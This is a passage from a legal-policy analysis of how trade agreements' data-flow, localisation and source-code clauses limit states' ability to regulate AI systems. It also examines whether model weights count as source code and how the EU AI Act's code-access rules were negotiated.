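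Before a CPTPP panel, the state could defend a local storage rule by saying that investigators need the logs after an accident or a crime. The other government would reply that investigators only need access to the logs, wherever the servers are. Maciel describes two laws, the US CLOUD Act and a 2018 Australian law, that require companies to produce data without telling them where to store it. The state would have to show why such a law would not work, for instance because a foreign law forbids the supplier to hand over the logs. Without such evidence, it would probably lose.

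The state's position would be weaker still under USMCA, where the storage duty would have to fit one of the general exceptions. RCEP would leave the decision to the state. Under the EU–New Zealand agreement, the privacy exception would help only if the duty protected users' privacy. A law that makes companies keep records of private conversations for a regulator may reduce it.

Parliament could avoid most of this trouble by replacing the storage duty with a duty to produce logs by a short deadline. It could then require local storage only from suppliers that had failed to produce them.

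### Do data-flow clauses go too far?

Rangel and colleagues, two of whom work for a US advocacy group critical of large technology companies, think that USMCA-style clauses endanger ordinary regulation. Trade tribunals define a "restriction" broadly, as anything with a limiting effect, so the clauses might cover privacy laws or taxes on the sale of data. They also worry about orders like the one the US Federal Trade Commission issued in 2021, which made a photo-storage company delete facial recognition models it had trained on unlawfully used customer photos. They argue that a foreign company could challenge such an order as a restriction on data flows. This argument seems weak, because the order punishes unlawful use of the data wherever it is stored.

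By one well-known count, governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions. That count is hard to apply to future laws because a government can lose over a single inconsistency even when its aim is legitimate and its measure is necessary, as *US–Gambling* shows. Researchers also disagree about where defences fail. Rangel and colleagues stress the necessity test, while Maciel writes that governments frequently prove necessity and then fail the condition on discrimination. If Maciel is right, careful drafting can save more laws than the count suggests.

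Defenders of open data flows point to the spread of restrictions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries in 2021. Rangel and colleagues respond that a trade database recorded 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel alone between 2009 and 2021, while steel exports kept growing. Neither count measures the restrictions' effects.

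The economic case for openness is stronger than the count. As Maciel explains, payments, logistics and remote services all depend on data transfers, and companies may leave a small market if complying with its data rules costs too much. Local servers also do not guarantee control, since a foreign government may have power over the company that runs them. But Maciel notes that some restrictions may serve a country's development.

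### The American reversal

The United States had done more than any other country to spread these clauses. In 2019 it proposed USMCA-style rules in WTO e-commerce talks, which came to involve more than 90 members. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, saying it needed room for domestic regulation. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, said fixing international rules before Congress had settled domestic ones would be "policy suicide". In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from sending Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, a restriction that might have breached the rules proposed in 2019.

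The withdrawal made a smaller agreement possible. Negotiators settled the text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024. It covers matters such as electronic signatures, paperless customs procedures, online consumer protection and spam, and it bars customs duties on electronic transmissions. It has no binding promises on data flows, localisation or source code, so it would not give another government new grounds to challenge the invented law's storage duty.

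WTO members disagree about whether it is a WTO agreement. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which its supporters have not obtained. In 2026 its 67 participants, about 40% of the WTO's members, announced interim arrangements for applying it among themselves, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The WTO's director-general agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives ratifications. At a General Council meeting in July, Pakistan objected that members had not approved this use of the organisation's staff and institutions, and India asked on what basis the arrangements operated. The United States said that the deal was not a WTO agreement. The participants sent written replies in September. Some have yet to complete their domestic procedures. Switzerland, for example, opened a public consultation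 in October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

### Enforcement by tariff

The United States blocked the 2022 security rulings by appealing them to the Appellate Body, which had no members. Even a final ruling may do little for a small country. When the United States failed to comply in the gambling dispute, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year.

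Large economies can put pressure on other countries without a ruling. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital-market rules that, in his view, discriminated against American companies. *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026) reported that the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers listed a growing range of South Korea's digital and data rules. South Korea was already under pressure over Coupang.

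Some of these demands are now in treaties. In their agreements with the United States, Malaysia and Cambodia promised to ensure data transfers "across trusted borders" for business. Rangel and colleagues note that the United States made no matching promise. It can therefore keep its own limits on sending sensitive data abroad while objecting to its partners' limits. Because such agreements have no binding dispute procedure, a partner accused of breaking its promise may face higher tariffs before any panel considers whether its law was necessary.

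## Can a state demand to see an AI system's source code?

A state can demand an AI system's source code unless it has promised not to, and many recent trade agreements contain such a promise. A source-code clause forbids a government from requiring foreign owners of software to hand over the source code or give access to it. Most of these clauses still let a regulator see the code of a system it is investigating. It is less clear whether a regulator may demand code before a system goes on sale, because no panel has yet ruled on a source-code clause.

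### Fear of forced technology transfer

Negotiators wrote the clauses to stop forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company give up valuable know-how as a condition of entering the market. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, traces the clauses to disputes between technology exporters, such as the United States and EU countries, and countries such as China. The exporters objected to officials using approval procedures to obtain code they did not need, or making companies share code with a local partner.

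The EU, Japan and the United States also put the clause into agreements with one another, although nobody suspected them of forcing transfers. Irion explains that they saw it as a model for later negotiations with other countries. China opposed a similar clause in the WTO e-commerce talks, and RCEP, which includes China, does not contain one.

In the Oxford policy brief *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) doubt that the clauses protect companies much, because the governments that force disclosure have not signed them and a company whose code is at stake normally cannot invoke them itself. Irion co-wrote the brief, so its criticisms are not independent of the 2022 article. By contrast, the Indian think tank CSEP, in *India EU Free Trade Agreement*, values the clause as protection for Indian technology firms abroad.

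Some investment rules ban forced transfer more directly. Article 9.10 of the CPTPP forbids a government from making an investor transfer "a particular technology, a production process or other proprietary knowledge" to a person in its territory. Investors can enforce this rule through arbitration and could win damages for a breach. A law that made AI suppliers share their code with a local partner would be an obvious target for such a claim. A regulator that reads the code at the company's offices and keeps no copy has a good argument that the company transferred nothing.

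### What the clauses forbid

The table compares five source-code clauses. Its entries for India's two agreements follow *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe 2026).

| Agreement | What the clause protects | Who may still demand code |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | No express exception for regulators |
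| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Software, and algorithms expressed in its source code | A regulator or court, for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Software | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| India–UK, Article 12.15 | Software, and algorithms embedded in its source code | Authorities, for investigations, inspections or proceedings |
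| India–EU, Article 9.9 | Software, including software inside products | Authorities, for investigations, inspections or proceedings with a legitimate policy aim, and for some competition cases |

The CPTPP clause is the oldest of the five and gives regulators the least freedom. It forbids governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use. The agreement does not define "mass-market", but the term presumably covers a public chatbot and probably excludes a system built for one hospital. A government may require changes to the code to make the software comply with the law, but the clause gives it no express right to see the code first.

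USMCA dropped the mass-market limit and extended the ban to algorithms, but it lets regulators and courts demand code for specific purposes if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The EU–UK clause applies whether or not the government makes access a condition of sale, and it defines most of its exceptions by purpose.

India's agreements differ mainly in detail. The UK agreement mentions "algorithmic accountability" as a reason for access, and Kushe criticises the EU agreement for leaving this out. The Week's *India-EU FTA* (2026) also lists critical infrastructure among the EU agreement's exceptions. The text of the EU agreement was still open to changes before signing when it came out in February 2026, according to *Digital Trade* (2026) from India's Department of Commerce.

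Governments have more freedom to demand source code when they buy AI systems for their own use. Digital-trade chapters usually exclude government procurement, so a ministry can require access to the code in the contract. Jones and colleagues warn that this may not help when the important component comes from a company further down the supply chain.

### Do the exceptions leave room for audits?

Irion argues that these clauses leave too little room for holding AI systems to account. On Irion's reading, the built-in exceptions let a regulator or court demand code when it enforces the law against a particular company, but they do not cover a general law that requires every supplier to pass an audit before release, or access for private auditors, academics and journalists.

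Irion also worries about application programming interfaces (APIs), which other programs use to send a system inputs and receive its outputs. APIs consist of source code too, so a law that made companies open them to researchers might breach the clause.

Access to source code matters because outside auditors often have to judge a system only by its outputs. Jones and colleagues warn that weak audits of this kind can create false confidence. Code review can find what such tests miss. In the Volkswagen scandal, American academics located the section of code used to cheat emissions tests. But they were investigating a known problem, and most of the clauses would allow access to code for that purpose.

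The treaty texts are less clear than Irion suggests that regulators may act only after a system is released. USMCA allows access for a specific "inspection" or "examination", and an official can inspect a particular system before it goes on sale. "Specific" more plausibly rules out a standing duty for every supplier to deposit its code than an inspection before release. Kushe likewise calls the India–EU exceptions reactive, but they too cover inspections and examinations.

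The EU–UK agreement can be read either way. Its exception for the safety of users online covers requirements that a regulator makes under domestic law, and its wording does not limit these to systems already on sale. For certification procedures, however, the agreement only confirms that the general exceptions apply. This supports Irion, because it implies that a certifier must justify a demand for code.

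Irion is also right that private auditors have little protection. USMCA's exception mentions only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities. The text does not address whether a regulator could hire an outside expert to read the code on its behalf.

The argument about APIs is weaker because a researcher who queries a system through an API learns how it behaves without seeing its code, and the clauses forbid only demands for the code. A law requiring companies to publish the interface's own code would be harder to defend.

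A state whose demand fits none of the built-in exceptions can still invoke the general exceptions, as it could in a dispute over services. It would have to prove that it needed the code. Mitchell, Let and Tang, quoted by Jones and colleagues, therefore advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional, high-risk cases. Irion agrees that a law limited to high-risk systems would be easier to defend than a broad audit duty, but stresses that the lack of agreed standards for AI oversight makes any defence riskier.

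Companies fear that inspectors will leak their secrets. *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (Newman, 2024) reported that a software industry lobby expected the EU's access rules to "jeopardize key trade secrets". The lobby also said that reading the code would take a very high level of technical understanding. These concerns justify strict confidentiality and skilled inspectors, but not keeping regulators out altogether. WTO rules already require members to protect code through copyright and trade-secret law, though a company may struggle to enforce those rights in a foreign court.

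### Are a model's weights source code?

A regulator may learn more from a trained model than from the code around it. If the model's numerical values, called weights, are not source code, a source-code clause does not stop a state from demanding them.

The CPTPP, the USMCA and the EU–UK agreement do not define "source code", so a panel would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning favours excluding an AI model's weights. Irion cites a dictionary that defines source code as a program in a source language, which a computer converts into another form before running it. Weights are numbers that a training process produces, and programmers do not write them in any language.

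EU law also treats source code and model weights separately. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the European Commission's inspections of AI models, lists "access to source code" and "access to model weights" as different items. A panel interpreting a treaty would not have to follow EU law, but the list shows how the EU, a frequent signatory, uses the terms.

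There are also arguments for reading "source code" more broadly. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition of the term and often use "code" for machine-learning models as well. They think a panel could reasonably extend the clause even to training data. Irion notes that code may still be source code even if no human wrote it. The exporting government could add that the clause exists to protect valuable technology, and that a competitor might gain more from the weights than from the code.

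The treaties' references to algorithms do not settle whether weights are protected. USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" and protects it only when it is expressed in the source code. Weights are usually stored in a separate file and contain numbers that the steps use, not the steps themselves. The UK's agreements with Ukraine and India help the regulating state more, because they protect an algorithm embedded in source code but not its expression in any other form. Even if weights do express an algorithm, the state could argue that they are another form.

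The argument that weights are not source code is stronger, but a government should still prepare a defence in case a panel disagrees.

### Inspection before release

Article 1 of the invented law lets the regulator demand a system's source code and trained model before release. Suppose the regulator wants to examine a foreign chatbot because it may help users carry out cyberattacks.

If the state's free trade agreement copied the CPTPP clause, the demand for source code would probably breach it, because the supplier could not sell a mass-market product without complying. The state would then have to rely on the general exceptions. The supplier's government would propose that the regulator test the chatbot first, and the state would need to explain what testing could not reveal.

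USMCA's wording would give the state a better chance. Article 1 says that the regulator "may" require access, so it can choose one system and record its reasons. Routine demands to every supplier would look much less like specific inspections. Article 1 also contains no safeguards against disclosure, so the state would need to provide them elsewhere in its law to use either USMCA's exception or the EU–UK exception for online safety.

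If weights are not source code, none of these clauses would bar the state from demanding the trained model. If they are, the state would need the same exceptions that it needs to demand the code.

Parliament could keep the inspection power and make it much safer. The regulator would request access to one system at a time, give written reasons and keep what it sees confidential. It would start with tests and documents, and ask for source code only if these left a question unanswered. The EU's AI Act has rules much like this for high-risk systems, and trade officials contributed to them.

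### How a trade agreement influenced the AI Act

In a note dated 9 April 2021, the European Commission's trade department asked the digital policy department to narrow the draft AI Act's rules on source code to match the EU–UK agreement, which had applied provisionally since January. The Commission was then finishing its proposal for the Act. Bertuzzi reported this for Euractiv in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023), using internal documents that Irion had obtained through a freedom of information request.

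Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade newsletter, quotes the details from Euractiv. The draft would have given "full" access to source code both to notified bodies, the independent auditors that assess some systems, and to the public authorities that enforce the law. The trade department wanted the word "full" removed in both places. It also asked for confidentiality duties and for auditors to get code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied with the law. The proposal the Commission published later that month included all of these changes.

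This is unusually direct evidence that a trade agreement changed an AI law before any litigation. But the change was fairly small. Auditors and authorities kept access to code, and a confidentiality duty need not hinder an inspection. The trade department asked for the changes, but the agreement's exceptions might have allowed the original wording, so Jones and colleagues go too far when they write that the EU "had to" reduce its ambitions.

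The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* notes that the Commission's trade department gave input on the AI Act. That case arose from a different request, and the Commission had withheld papers partly to protect its position in the WTO e-commerce talks. It gave wider access in September 2024, after the Act had passed.

### What EU regulators can see now

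Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 74*, national authorities can obtain a high-risk AI system's source code only by reasoned request, and only if two conditions are met. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Documentation and training data are easier to obtain, since authorities can have full access to them where their tasks require it, through an API if appropriate.

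The original Act gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the same powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments made the office the sole supervisor of most of those systems, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Until those requirements apply, authorities will have little use for their power to demand source code under Article 74.

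The European Commission has more freedom with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can request access to a model, including its source code, to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when other information is insufficient. It does not have to try testing the model before asking for code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The 2026 implementing rules let it request as much access as the company's own employees have.

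If the Commission used this power on a British company, it would still have to comply with the EU–UK agreement. An investigation into a model's dangers would probably fall under the exception for the safety of users online. A check on whether the company had given its customers proper documentation would fit that exception less well.

### Proposals for better clauses

Jones and colleagues would rather drop source-code clauses and rely on the trade-secret articles that many agreements already contain. Governments could rewrite those articles to ban the disclosure or use of secrets only when it is "contrary to honest commercial practices", and to state that they do not cover regulation. Companies would then have to protect their secrets in each country's courts, which Jones and colleagues admit can be difficult.

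If governments keep the clauses, the brief recommends defining source code narrowly, so that it excludes APIs. It also recommends extending the exceptions to assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator, so that the auditor need not be a public body, and allowing workers, consumers and researchers to obtain information, including in disputes that never reach a court.

The brief's boldest suggestion is a broad carve-out for AI regulation, modelled on the privacy exception in the EU–New Zealand agreement, which lets each side choose its own safeguards. Negotiators would not have to update the exceptions whenever the technology changes, but a government might be able to present a forced transfer as an AI safety measure. *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (Irion, 2021), a study for a German consumer federation, had suggested reducing that risk by limiting the clause to forced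 transfers for dishonest commercial practices.

Newer treaties have adopted some of the more modest ideas. The UK–Singapore agreement exempts measures for monitoring compliance with codes of conduct and standards. The UK–Ukraine agreement drops the requirement that an inspection be "specific". It also lets designated conformity assessment bodies demand source code, which Jones and colleagues interpret as allowing checks before release. The agreement does not define those bodies, so private auditors still cannot be sure they qualify.

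The United States withdrew its support for the source code clause in 2023. New Zealand left it out of its agreement with the UK after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. However, New Zealand's agreement with the EU includes one.

The EU continues to include the clause, for example in its digital trade agreement with Singapore. In *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, the digital rights group EDRi objects that even the exceptions are subject to proportionality tests. In May 2026, the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for trade agreements that preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also called for civil society and independent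 researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. The exceptions built into USMCA and the EU–UK agreement do not cover access for these groups.
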